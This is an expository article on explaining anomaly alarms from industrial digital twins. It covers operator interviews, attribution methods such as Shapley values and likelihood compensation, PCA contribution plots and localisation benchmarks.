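- For any signal in the chart, the dashboard plots the measured trend next to a "normal" trend, which is the autoencoder's output.
- It lists the alarms that the control system raised during the anomaly, with their descriptions.
- A short text summarises the rest. It comes from a template with rules, for instance that a score above the 75th percentile counts as "very high".

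Dix and colleagues classify the trend comparison as a counterfactual explanation, an account of what would have to be different for the data to count as normal. The usual method searches for the smallest change that would turn the anomaly into normal data. Using the autoencoder's output avoids this search, but the output is only an approximation. For the pump with the dirty flow meter, the dashboard would plot 160 litres per minute as the normal flow, although a healthy pump at that load delivers 170. The fingerprints can also be ambiguous. A dirty flow meter and a leak just ahead of it can leave the same fingerprint, so a crew relying on the log entry "meter cleaned" might go to the wrong place.

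In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at LEAG's training centre and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. They included control-room and field operators, with experience ranging from a few months to decades. Each rated the parts of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

All five gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it would show where to send the field operator. Most rated the trend comparison "absolutely helpful". Their existing screens don't show it, and they have to look up a sensor's normal limits in the control system's settings. The operators thought the list of alarms would help, because finding the alarms that belong to one anomaly takes time they may not have. The researchers had doubted this, since every alarm already appears on the existing screens. The operators considered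 similar past cases useful mainly where the logbook records what caused them. The text summary has no rating because the researchers added it after the interviews, at the operators' suggestion.

The operators agreed that AI should alert them and never intervene by itself. Their screens are already full, so they could imagine the dashboard on a separate screen, or on an existing one when they call it up. The field operators saw no need for a mobile app, since they discuss an anomaly with their colleagues in the control room before they go out. The sensor names follow an industry code known as KKS, which only experienced operators read easily. The researchers had not expected this problem and added a decoder.

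The operators worried most about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. A "chronic dissenter" who always clicked "reject" could teach the system to hide real anomalies, and colleagues might attach contradictory explanations to the same event.

The ratings deserve limited weight. The dashboard's developers demonstrated it to five people and then asked them how helpful it was. Nobody used it to diagnose a fault, and it ran on recorded data outside the live plant. The operators' reasons are better evidence than their scores, because the operators described specific searches that they now do by hand and would be glad to avoid.

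The ring chart's success is largely compatible with what Pashami and colleagues argue, even though the chart is a form of attribution. A chart of sensors does little to show how severe a fault is or how to plan a difficult repair. But it helps with the first of their four tasks, finding the component where the problem occurred, and the operators valued it for this. The chart also divides up the deviation from normal rather than the output of a prediction model, which makes it more relevant to an alarm than many other attributions.

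### Advice that people do not follow

In a large car factory, car bodies wait for final assembly in a buffer of up to 27 lanes, each holding up to 15 bodies. A supervisor picks the next body using rules of thumb, because several difficult cars in a row can stop the line. Developers trained an AI agent to make this choice, and in simulations it made the plant considerably more productive. The developers had not considered what explanations the supervisors would need. In operation, the supervisors tended to ignore recommendations that differed much from their own choices, although only these could have improved their decisions.

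The developers suspect that the supervisors could not tell whether the advice was sound, and could not have justified themselves to a manager if they had followed it and the line had stopped. They base this on conversations in the factory, and did not test whether explanations would have changed the supervisors' behaviour.

Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions for smart production*, gave a 31-question survey to all eleven production planners responsible for a multinational manufacturer's German plants. The survey concerned software that would propose production schedules, either to repair a plan after a missed delivery or to draw up the regular daily plan. This is optimisation rather than anomaly detection, but it resembles a digital twin that recommends an action.

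Six of the eleven planners would not trust a repaired schedule without additional information, and eight would not trust a daily plan without it. The daily plan is more complex but less urgent, so the planners wanted more explanation where they had more time to read it. For the repaired schedule, none required full insight into the software. All accepted good ratings on the relevant measures if the software described the solution and explained the ratings.

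None of them said they would trust the software unconditionally to repair schedules, even if it had done so well in the past. One said no, three wanted descriptions of the solutions, and seven wanted both descriptions and an explanation of how the software found the solutions. The Infineon engineers gave more weight to past results. These attitudes can be compatible if a track record earns trust in a system in general and an explanation helps with a particular case.

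Nine of the eleven planners wanted information about the search to be no longer than a tooltip, but eight asked for a detailed description of the algorithms. Those who wanted both may plan to read the detailed description once and use the short version day to day. One planner suggested logging the full account without displaying it.

### Needs by role

The people who deal with an alarm make different decisions about it, and there is much better evidence about some of these decisions than about others.

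| Role | What the person needs from an explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Whether the alarm is real, where it comes from, how the signal should look, which other alarms belong to it | Interviews at Boxberg by Dix and colleagues; user tests by the EXPLAIN Project |
| Field operator | Which equipment to inspect, by a readable name, and what earlier repairs found | Interviews at Boxberg |
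| Maintenance analyst or technician | The source of the anomaly, how certain it is, suitable alarm settings, time to plan the work | EXPLAIN Project; two technicians interviewed by Siemens |
| Process engineer | Why something went wrong, where to look, whether the model holds outside the usual settings | Four interviews by Mević and Krivić |
| Model developer | Whether the model relies on the wrong signals | Eleven data scientists interviewed by Siemens; judgement of Pashami and colleagues |
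| Manager | The cost of downtime and the savings from a repair | Judgement of Pashami and colleagues |
| Safety assessor | Evidence that the system is safe to use | Five safety and certification engineers interviewed by Siemens |

Developers need information that would only distract an operator. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a fault that happened to occur only in winter during the year of training data. A model may learn to rely on the outdoor temperature and miss the same fault in summer. An attribution that ranks outdoor temperature first would let the developer spot this before the model goes into use. The operator would have no explanation to examine in summer, because the missed fault would not raise an alarm.

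Siemens found wide disagreement among the people it interviewed about whether safety assessors need explanations. Some thought that testing the system's inputs and outputs was enough for certification, while others expected explanations to help authorities understand the model, or even to become mandatory. Siemens also reports that authorities generally do not accept statistical measures such as accuracy as proof of safety, and that some companies have stopped planned launches as a result.

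Some jobs combine several of these needs. In *How to Explain It to a Model Manager?*, Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2023) showed ten participants a mock-up of a display for someone who manages many quality-control AI systems. In the example, a measure of the model's accuracy falls from 61 to 37 per cent after the factory changes its soldering paste. The display links the paste change to the drop, suggests actions and later shows whether they worked. Degen and colleagues conclude that explanations for such a person can come from both the factory and the AI, and should enable that person to act.

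Developers may be better at guessing users' needs than the literature suggests. Heider and colleagues first had data scientists fill in the questionnaire as they thought the planners would. The data scientists had a good idea of what the planners would answer, although they themselves would have preferred statistical assurances. But they had worked on these planners' problems for some time, and a vendor with no access to the plant would probably do worse.

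### Computing time

Siemens lists computational complexity among the obstacles to using explanations on a large scale, and the EXPLAIN Project warns that some methods require a very large amount of computation. The clearest example is computing the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. The popular attribution method SHAP uses this rule.

The Shapley value of the pump's flow reading is the average amount it adds to the anomaly score over all the orders in which the three sensor readings can be introduced. The calculation starts with every sensor at a reference value, such as the 30 amperes, 150 litres per minute and 4.0 bar that the model expected on the ordinary day, which gives a score of 0. Replacing these values one by one with the readings from the day of the alarm, 34 amperes, 140 litres per minute and 4.4 bar, brings the score to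 8. The flow reading adds about 0.9 if it comes first, 2.7 if second and 4.4 if last, so its Shapley value is about 2.7.

In general, the Shapley value of signal *i* among *n* signals is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here, v(S) is the score when the signals in the set S have their measured values and all others have their reference values. The sum runs over every set S that can be formed from the other signals. Each signal can be at either its measured or its reference value, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the model has to compute a score for each. Every additional signal doubles the work. If one run of the model takes a millisecond and the runs follow one another, the times are:

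| Signals | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

Many plants have several hundred signals, so software has to approximate, for example by averaging over a random sample of orders. A thousand random orders of 300 signals take about 300,000 runs, or five minutes, which is half the time the IChemE Safety Centre allows an operator for a whole alarm. Parallel computing shortens this, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders. Software can also put the 300 signals into ten groups, one for each subsystem. The exact calculation then takes a second, but it identifies only the subsystem, not the signal. Decision trees have exact shortcuts, but these do not work for neural networks in general.

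More computation does not guarantee a better explanation, and in the pump example the choice of reference values matters more than the precision of the calculation. Current and pressure also get 2.7 each, so the exact Shapley values attribute the anomaly equally to all three sensors. If the reference values are instead those of a healthy pump at the present load (34 amperes, 170 litres per minute and 4.4 bar), the flow reading gets the full 8 and the other two get zero. Boxberg's ring chart avoids the extra computation, because the autoencoder has already produced the reconstruction errors when it raises the alarm.

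### Requirements and their costs

The table lists what people said they wanted or found helpful. Finding out whether an explanation makes them faster or more accurate takes a different kind of test.

| Requirement | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Top rating from all five operators interviewed by Dix and colleagues; engineers interviewed by Mević and Krivić ask where to look | Almost no computing if the software uses existing residuals, but these can also implicate healthy sensors; exact Shapley values are out of reach for large plants |
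| Cause | Technicians interviewed by Siemens; operators' causal reasoning observed by the EXPLAIN Project | Engineers' time to supply knowledge of the plant, since attribution alone does not identify causes |
| Comparison with normal | Mostly "absolutely helpful" at Boxberg | No extra computing with an autoencoder, but the fault can distort the "normal" trend |
| Past cases | Helpful at Boxberg if the logbook records the cause; confusing when overlaid on current data in the flotation prototype | A well-kept repair log and a second model to find similar cases; little help with new faults |
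| Uncertainty | Stressed by the EXPLAIN Project and by technicians interviewed by Siemens | Extra modelling and testing; some users misunderstand the display |
| Speed | Boxberg operators want to avoid manual searches; nine of the eleven planners surveyed by Heider and colleagues want a tooltip | Less detail on the screen; separate computing services for demanding methods |
| Fit with existing screens | Boxberg operators want the display on demand or on a separate screen, with readable sensor names | Connections to old control systems, translation of equipment codes, and one more display competing for attention |

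## Explaining a deviation rather than a prediction

The ring chart that the Boxberg operators liked divides up a deviation, whereas most published attribution methods divide up a prediction. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, argue that such methods are therefore the wrong tools for explaining an alarm. Standard attribution explains why the model predicted a certain value, but the user of a digital twin wants to know why the measurement differs from that value.

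Suppose a model predicts that an office building will use 300 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, and the meter shows 400. Standard attribution may correctly show that the heat raised the prediction from its usual 250 to 300, but the owner wants to know why the building used 100 kilowatts more than predicted.

### The doubly black-box setting

Idé and Abe of IBM Research assume a user who can see neither the model's internals nor its training data, a setting they call "doubly black-box". The user can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions, but she can do this easily and as often as she likes. In a grey-box setting she could also inspect the model's internals, and in a white-box setting she could inspect the training data as well.

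They have building management in mind, where different vendors often supply the climate control, the sensors and the data systems, each with proprietary technology. An owner can have the whole system without knowing how it produces its forecasts. The same could be true of a plant that buys its twin as a service, though it was not true at Boxberg, where LEAG supplied the training data itself. Even a plant that buys its twin usually keeps records of its recent measurements, so the training data may be easier to approximate than the model.

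### Three standard methods

Let f(x) be the model's prediction for the inputs x = (x₁, …, x_M), and let y be the measured value of the predicted quantity.

LIME draws random points xⁿ near x, typically about 1,000, obtains the model's prediction at each, and fits a linear model to them. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the slopes βᵢ that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ [f(xⁿ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⁿ]² + ν Σᵢ |βᵢ|

The second term pushes small slopes to zero, which keeps the explanation short. The score of input i is its slope βᵢ.

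Integrated gradients need a baseline x⁰, a set of "default" input values. The score of input i is its distance from the baseline times the average slope of f on the straight line from x⁰ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰).

The Shapley value of input i is the weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) from the previous section, but v(S) is now a prediction instead of an anomaly score. The inputs in S have their measured values, and the others either take baseline values or vary as they do in the data. In the second case, v(S) is an average, and the Shapley values add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction. Computing that average requires data, and choosing a baseline is hard without knowing the plant. Only LIME works in the doubly black-box setting without further information.

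### Why the measured value drops out

None of the three formulas contains y. Idé and Abe prove that the attributions stay the same even when the formulas are applied to the deviation, F(x, y) = f(x) − y, instead of to f(x).

The formal definition is in a companion paper, Idé and Abe's *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023). An attribution method is deviation-agnostic if every score stays the same when y becomes y + Δ, for any model, any sample and any Δ. The proof takes a few lines for each method:

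- **Integrated gradients.** Changing xᵢ does not change y, so the slope of f(x) − y with respect to xᵢ equals the slope of f(x). The integral is the same.
- **Shapley values.** Subtracting y lowers v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) by the same amount, so y cancels in every difference.
- **LIME.** The squared term becomes [f(xⁿ) − y − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⁿ]². Since y is the same for all the random points, the intercept absorbs it, and the penalty does not apply to the intercept. The best slopes stay as they were.

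The three results have a common source. Idé and Abe show that Shapley values agree with integrated gradients averaged over many baselines, up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion, and that LIME's slopes are the limit of integrated gradients per unit of distance as the baseline approaches the input.

For example, suppose a model predicts a sensor reading with f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the prediction is 7, and Shapley values and integrated gradients both give x₁ a score of 6 and x₂ a score of 1. These scores are the same whether the sensor measures 7, as predicted, or 10, which is 3 higher than predicted.

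The theorem covers f(x) − y but not every function of the deviation. Applied to the squared residual (f(x) − y)² with y = 10, both methods give −78 and −13. These scores depend on y but keep the 6:1 split, and they are hard to use. The squared residual is 100 at the baseline and 9 at the input, and the scores divide up the difference of −91. They therefore explain why the error is smaller than at (0, 0), which is not what a user wants to know. With y = 7 the scores are −42 and −7, although there is no error to explain. With y = 3.5 both scores are zero, although the prediction is twice the measurement, because the squared residual is the same at the baseline and the input.

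### Likelihood compensation

*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that holds the measured y fixed and computes how far the inputs would have to move for the model to predict it. In the example, a correction (δ₁, δ₂) raises the prediction from 7 to 10 if 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 3. Many corrections satisfy this, such as (1.5, 0) and (0, 3), but the smallest by sum of squares is (1.2, 0.6). If the sensor had measured 4, the smallest correction would have been (−1.2, −0.6), and if it had measured 7, the smallest correction would have been zero.

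Likelihood compensation generalises this correction to noisy data and models that are not linear. The derivation has four steps:

1. Turn the prediction into a probability. Assume that y equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability density of y, which is [y − f(x)]²/(2σ²) plus a term that does not depend on the prediction.
2. Estimate σ² from the squared residuals of other recent samples, giving more weight to those with similar inputs. With too few samples, an engineer has to supply a value.
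3. Look for the correction δ that makes the measured y most probable, which means minimising [y − f(x + δ)]²/(2σ²), while x + δ stays close to x.
4. Replace "close" with two penalties, one on the squares of the corrections and one on their absolute values.

For N samples that share one explanation, such as the 24 hours of a day, the objective is to minimise

(1/N) Σₜ [yₜ − f(xₜ + δ)]² / (2σₜ²) + (λ/2) Σᵢ δᵢ² + ν Σᵢ |δᵢ|

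The λ penalty limits the overall size of the correction and shares it among related inputs. The ν penalty sets small corrections to exactly zero, so the user has fewer inputs to consider. In the example, with σ² = 1, no ν penalty and λ close to zero, the solution is the smallest correction, (1.2, 0.6). With λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, values that Idé and Abe used in one of their tests, the solution is about (1.11, 0.45). Raising ν to 0.6 gives (1.2, 0), which removes x₂ from the explanation.

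Because the user has no formula for f, the software estimates the slopes of f by changing the inputs slightly and observing the predictions. It starts near δ = 0 and repeatedly changes each correction in proportion to the remaining deviation times the slope, then shrinks it towards zero. With a step size of 0.1, the first step in the example leads to (0.59, 0.29). The software stops when the added penalty would cancel any further improvement in fit. If no nearby input would produce the measured value, it stops where the slope is zero and leaves part of the deviation unexplained.

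### What the tests found

Idé and Abe first used a function with exact solutions, f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂), at the input (½, 0), where the prediction is 0, and compared measured values of 1, 0 and −1. Likelihood compensation gives x₁ corrections of −1/6, 0 and +1/6, and gives x₂ no correction. LIME gives −2π for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in all three cases, including the one with no anomaly. Shapley values are zero for both inputs in all three. Integrated gradients give (−2, 0) from the baseline (0, 0) but (−2/3, 8/3) from (0, 1), so the choice of baseline alone determines whether x₂ receives a nonzero attribution.

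They then took outliers from public datasets. For one Boston district, the correction for the average number of rooms was negative, meaning that the homes had too many rooms for their low price. A California district had unusually large households, but all the methods that use the model gave household size a score near zero because it hardly affects house prices there. Simply comparing each input with its average would have ranked household size near the top.

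Idé and colleagues also found that, with 13 inputs, exact Shapley values took about an hour per sample to compute on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds. When they resampled the data, the three largest Shapley scores varied by 35 per cent of their mean.

Nobody knows which input was responsible for an odd house price, so these tests can show only how the methods behave, not which is most accurate. They also suggest that the methods agree more than the theorem implies. For the five largest outliers in each of three datasets, Idé and Abe compared the top quarter of inputs under each method with the top quarter under likelihood compensation. On average, 80 to 100 per cent matched for LIME and 67 to 80 per cent for Shapley values. In a linear model without the ν penalty, the corrections are always proportional to LIME's slopes. The main advantages of likelihood compensation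 are therefore the sign and size of its scores, and that they vanish when nothing is wrong. An operator who only wants a ranked list of sensors might notice little difference.

### The office building

The industrial test used an office building in India. A commercial tool that the researchers could not inspect predicted the building's electricity use from 12 inputs describing the weather, the hour and the day of the week. At the start of the project, the researchers asked ten professionals which explanations they would find most useful. The professionals prioritized the uncertainty of forecasts and the diagnosis of past anomalies. In the 2024 talk *Explaining what went wrong*, Idé describes the practical problem behind the case. An owner saw consumption depart from the forecast and suspected the air conditioning.

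One month of hourly data contained two obvious anomalies, on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The researchers computed one correction for each day. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were for the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. The building had used electricity on a weekday as if it were a weekend. Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, and the model had no holiday calendar. The researchers concluded that the building's equipment was most likely fine.

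LIME showed much the same weekly pattern with or without an anomaly. Comparing each input with its average mostly picked up changes in the weather. The researchers left out Shapley values and integrated gradients because they had no training data or baseline, although a month of hourly records might have served as a rough substitute.

This is a good example of an explanation that could prevent a needless inspection. However, it covers only one building, and the reported expert feedback is little more than a statement that the professionals "highly appreciated" such insights. The researchers report no ratings and don't compare the explanations with what the professionals would have concluded from a calendar. They had also set λ and ν to give the level of detail that the experts preferred. Idé said in a talk that the method pinpointed the root cause, which overstates the result. The method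 identified the weekend indicators, and a person connected them to the holiday. IBM has since turned the method into a product.

### Attributing the anomaly score

Shapley values can explain an anomaly if v(S) is a more suitable quantity than the prediction. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), which deals with faults in chip production, notes that the prediction is the usual choice for v but not the only one. In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) use the anomaly score instead. The squared residual in the example above shows that changing v in this way is not enough if the baseline is fixed, and their main contribution is a way to avoid a fixed baseline.

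They define v(S) as the lowest anomaly score that the detector can give when the signals in S keep their measured values and the others may change to nearby values. The absent signals thus take whatever values make the sample look most normal. In the linear example with y = 10, either input alone could remove the deviation, so v is zero unless both keep their measured values, when it is 9. Each input gets 4.5. (This and the next calculation leave out a small penalty that keeps the substitute values near the measured ones.)

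| Method | Scores when y = 7 | Scores when y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, without its penalty | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients of the prediction | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| The same, of the squared residual | −42 and −7 | −78 and −13 |
| Smallest correction | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.6 |
| Takeishi and Kawahara's Shapley values of the squared residual | 0 and 0 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

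The scores in the last two rows both depend on the deviation, but they divide it differently between the inputs. The smallest correction gives x₁ twice the score because the prediction is twice as sensitive to it. Takeishi and Kawahara's method gives equal scores because each input could have accounted for the whole deviation. Neither answer is wrong, and the data don't show which input is faulty.

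With more signals, the method can be better at picking out the faulty sensor. For the pump with the dirty flow meter, the exact Shapley values with an ordinary day as reference were 2.7 for all three sensors. Under Takeishi and Kawahara's definition, the flow reading gets about 4.7, and current and pressure get about 1.7 each. The measured current and pressure are consistent with each other, so the score rises only when the flow reading is added to them.

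Finding the lowest score for every set S would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara find it only for the empty set and for each signal alone, then average the results. They consider this fast enough for 100 to 500 signals. In one test, they altered a single feature in normal data from six public datasets, mostly medical, and checked how high each method ranked that feature. With a Gaussian mixture as the detector, their method beat kernel SHAP, a popular approximation of Shapley values, on five of the six. On the sixth, a dataset of network attacks, scoring each feature separately did much better than either method. They describe their aim as interpretation because they think strict localisation requires a physical or causal model of the system.

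A more serious reason for caution is that a test based on the Shapley value can identify a healthy sensor as the anomalous one. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies a statistical model of two sensors in which only the second is anomalous. For some kinds of dependence between the sensors, the probability that the test identifies the first sensor instead approaches one as the anomaly grows. A test that uses one fixed term of the Shapley calculation keeps that probability fairly small. Signals in a plant are rarely independent, and Shapley's fairness rules do not protect against this error.

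### Baselines and penalties

Researchers have tried to improve the baseline as well as avoid it. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) draws SHAP's background data from a context similar to the anomaly's rather than from the whole dataset. For a building, that might mean comparing a Monday morning with other working mornings. This method requires such data, and it doesn't prevent impossible combinations of readings, a problem that affects most systems whose state evolves over time, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

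Likelihood compensation removes the dependence on an arbitrary baseline, as Idé and Abe say, but the correction still depends on the choice of penalties. With only a very small λ penalty, the correction in the linear example is (1.2, 0.6). With only a very small ν penalty, it is (1.5, 0), and x₂ drops out although the model and the data are the same. The correction also depends on units. If x₂ were recorded in units a tenth as large, the smallest correction would fall almost entirely on x₁. Idé and Abe therefore recommend first scaling every input to the same variance, which is sensible but is also a choice. They say that users have to tune ν by hand for each application.

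The corrected inputs can also be physically impossible. Idé and Abe suggest adding a penalty for infeasible regions, which requires someone to describe them. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) takes a related approach to autoencoders and restricts the correction to a few selected signals. For a rotor imbalance, it changed only two vibration signals, whereas the methods it was compared with changed all of them. On industrial data, 1,338 of its 1,350 explanations were valid, which usually means the detector accepts the corrected data as normal.

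### How certain is an attribution?

A correction of 1.2 is of little use if 0.2 or 2.2 would have been nearly as plausible. Generative perturbation analysis, from the companion paper by Idé and Abe, extends likelihood compensation to give each input a probability distribution instead of a single score. It starts by assuming that corrections are probably near zero. It also treats the noise level as unknown, which makes it less sensitive to an occasional bad measurement. Bayes' rule then gives a joint distribution of all the corrections. The method draws a separate curve for each input by varying that input's correction and holding the others at their most probable values.

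On the Boston data, the new method produced curves of different widths, and the number of rooms and the share of low-income residents stood out. BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, gave every input a curve of the same width because its variance does not depend on the model under study. For three California outliers taken together, the new method gave latitude a sharp peak below zero, which means that districts this expensive would look more ordinary further south.

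The curves may be too narrow when a change in one input can compensate for a change in another. In the linear example, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the best value of δ₁ is 1.19. The standard deviation of δ₁ is 0.16 if δ₂ is held fixed, but 0.64 if δ₂ may also vary, because a larger δ₂ can make up for a smaller δ₁. Idé and Abe compare the shapes of the curves but do not test whether the curves contain the right correction as often as they should, which would require anomalies with known causes.

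Later work also includes uncertainty in the anomaly score itself. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) predicts combinations of features from one another, each with a mean and a variance, so a deviation counts for less where the prediction is uncertain. It then traces the score back to the original features. This use of uncertainty is closer to what the ten building professionals requested, since they had asked about the uncertainty of forecasts, not of explanations.

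### When the output sensor is wrong

Likelihood compensation scores only the inputs. Suppose a twin predicts the pump's flow from its motor current, at five litres per minute per ampere. The motor draws 34 amperes, so the twin expects 170 litres per minute, but the dirty meter reads 140. The method takes 140 as given and finds that the current should have been 28 amperes. It therefore assigns a correction of −6 amperes to a healthy motor, and it cannot score the flow meter because the meter's reading is the output.

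Idé and Abe reply that y does not have to be exactly right, because the method treats it as a noisy measurement. A noisier output leads to smaller corrections. With λ = 0.5 and no ν penalty, raising σ² from 1 to 10 reduces the correction in the linear example from about (1.09, 0.55) to (0.6, 0.3). They say the problem is ill-posed for any attribution method if the error in y far exceeds the assumed noise.

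That is true of any method that can only score the inputs of one model. But faulty meters are a common cause of alarms, and a plant usually has other signals to compare. A healthy pump drawing 34 amperes delivers the observed outlet pressure of 4.4 bar, so a second model that predicts current from pressure would find no deviation, and the flow meter would become the most likely cause. An autoencoder treats all three signals alike, and its residuals already rank flow first. Anyone who uses likelihood compensation in a plant should inspect the output sensor as well.

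## Finding the sensor where the fault began

Localisation means identifying the sensor, actuator or component where an anomaly began. In the pump example, the dirty flow meter had the largest residual, so choosing the most unusual signal gave the right answer. This method often fails because a fault can make healthy signals look wrong. The model can spread the error to them, as the pump's autoencoder did to motor current and pressure, and the plant can spread the fault's effects through its pipes and controllers.

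*From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an attack on a test waterworks in which the controller's response spreads the effects to other parts of the plant. The attacker fixes a feed tank's level reading at a constant low value. The controller responds as if the tank were nearly empty, and the tank overflows. By then, the pumps and flows may deviate more from normal than the level reading, which is only low.

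### Contribution plots and smearing

Process engineers met this problem long before they used neural networks. Since the early 1990s, many have monitored plants with principal component analysis (PCA), which works like a linear autoencoder. PCA summarises the normal joint movements of the sensors in a few patterns called components, and each component has a weight, or loading, for every sensor. If x is the list of readings, each measured from its own average, and the columns of P hold the loadings, the expected values are PPᵀx and the residuals are

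x̃ = (I − PPᵀ)x

The anomaly score is the sum of the squared residuals, and a contribution plot shows each squared residual as a bar. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013) call these plots by far the most popular way to look for the cause of an alarm in this kind of monitoring. The plots are easy to compute and need no records of past faults. Boxberg's ring chart applies much the same idea to an autoencoder.

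Suppose three sensors are normally equal, so that one component with equal loadings describes them. One sensor now reads 3 and the others read 0. The model replaces every reading with the average, which is 1, so the residuals are 2, −1 and −1 and the contributions are 4, 1 and 1. The faulty sensor ranks first, but a third of the score belongs to sensors with nothing wrong. Engineers call this smearing. (The pump with the dirty flow meter is the same case with a fault twice as large in the other direction. Its scaled residuals were −4, 2 and 2.)

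Smearing can also reverse the ranking. Suppose two sensors have loadings of 0.9 and 0.436, which means that the second normally moves by about 0.48 when the first moves by 1. A fault adds 1 to the first reading, while the second correctly stays at 0. The model predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first sensor and 0.9 × 0.436 = 0.39 for the second, which leaves residuals of 0.19 and −0.39. The healthy sensor gets 81 per cent of the score because the model relies so heavily on the faulty one. A larger fault would not change that share, because both residuals grow in proportion.

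Engineers usually scale all sensors to the same variance first. With only two sensors, this makes the loadings equal and so the residuals are equal too, but with three or more, a healthy sensor can still get the highest score. For example, suppose two pipes with independent and equally variable flows join to form a third, and the only fixed relation is that the first two flows add up to the third. After scaling, the meter on the joint pipe gets half the score and the other two get a quarter each, whichever of the three is faulty.

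### Letting one sensor change at a time

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proposed a different measure. The reconstruction-based contribution of a sensor is the amount by which the anomaly score would fall if that sensor alone could take whatever value fits best:

RBCᵢ = x̃ᵢ² / c̃ᵢᵢ

Here, c̃ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal element of I − PPᵀ. It is small for a sensor that the model reproduces closely, so dividing by it corrects for a residual that is smaller than the fault.

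| Example | Squared residuals | Reconstruction-based contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal sensors, the first reads 3 | 4, 1, 1 | 6, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Loadings 0.9 and 0.436, the first is off by 1 | 0.04, 0.15 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Joining pipes, the first meter is off by 1 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.13 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

With three equal sensors, changing the faulty reading from 3 to 0 lowers the anomaly score from 6 to 0, whereas changing a healthy reading lowers it only to 4.5. With two sensors the method ties, because the readings would fit the model equally well if the first were 0 or the second were 0.48. This tie is correct, since a single broken relation does not show which sensor is faulty. Similarly, when two thermometers disagree, a third shows which one is wrong.

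Alcala and Qin prove that when one sensor has a fault large enough to swamp normal variation, no healthy sensor gets a higher reconstruction-based contribution than the faulty one. Because I − PPᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, c̃ᵢᵢc̃ⱼⱼ ≥ c̃ᵢⱼ², and dividing by c̃ᵢᵢ gives the result. They call this a guarantee of correct diagnosis, which is slightly too strong because the proof allows ties. To single out one sensor, a plant needs at least two independent relations among its signals. The example with three equal sensors has two, but the joining pipes have only one.

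Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 smaller faults in a process with six sensors. The anomaly score detected 78 per cent of them. Picking the sensor with the largest squared residual was correct for 78.3 per cent of the detected faults, and picking the one with the largest reconstruction-based contribution was correct for 90.9 per cent. The choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of method. With a combined score that also counts how extreme the readings are within the normal pattern, the two methods' accuracy rose to 95.3 and 97.9 per cent.

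*Fault diagnosis using contribution plots without smearing effect on non-faulty variables* (Liu, 2012) later used the mathematics of missing data to derive a contribution plot that does not smear a fault's effect onto healthy sensors, and compared it with alternatives on two benchmark processes.

### More than one faulty sensor

If two of the three equal sensors read 3 and the third correctly reads 0, the residuals are 1, 1 and −2. Both measures now rank the healthy sensor first, because the method works like a majority vote.

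Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated such double faults among six sensors. Ranking sensors by squared residuals was correct in at most 7 per cent of cases at any fault size. Comparing each reading with its own average did better overall than all three types of contribution they tested. They showed that every type smears a fault's effect onto other sensors, that smearing tends to be worse between closely correlated sensors, and that the result depends on how many components the engineer keeps. They recommend detecting anomalies from all the sensors together and then locating them by each sensor's own deviation, unless the components have a clear physical meaning.

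This advice works when the fault is large compared with ordinary variation, but it would have failed for the pump. On the day of the alarm, motor current and pressure were each 40 per cent of the way from the middle of their healthy range to its edge, while flow was 20 per cent of the way. Comparing each sensor with its own middle value would therefore have ranked the dirty flow meter last. The simulated sensors were also not connected to controllers, so a fault in one could not change what the others measured.

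### Plants where the answer is known

To measure localisation in a realistic plant, researchers need to know where each anomaly began. Most tests use two datasets from iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes both. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) comes from a small working treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators, and covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Water Distribution (WADI) has three stages and 127 signals, and covers 14 normal days and two with attacks. The people who ran the test plants carried out the attacks and labelled which devices they manipulated and when.

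The third common benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of an anonymised chemical plant in which researchers can introduce faults of their choice.

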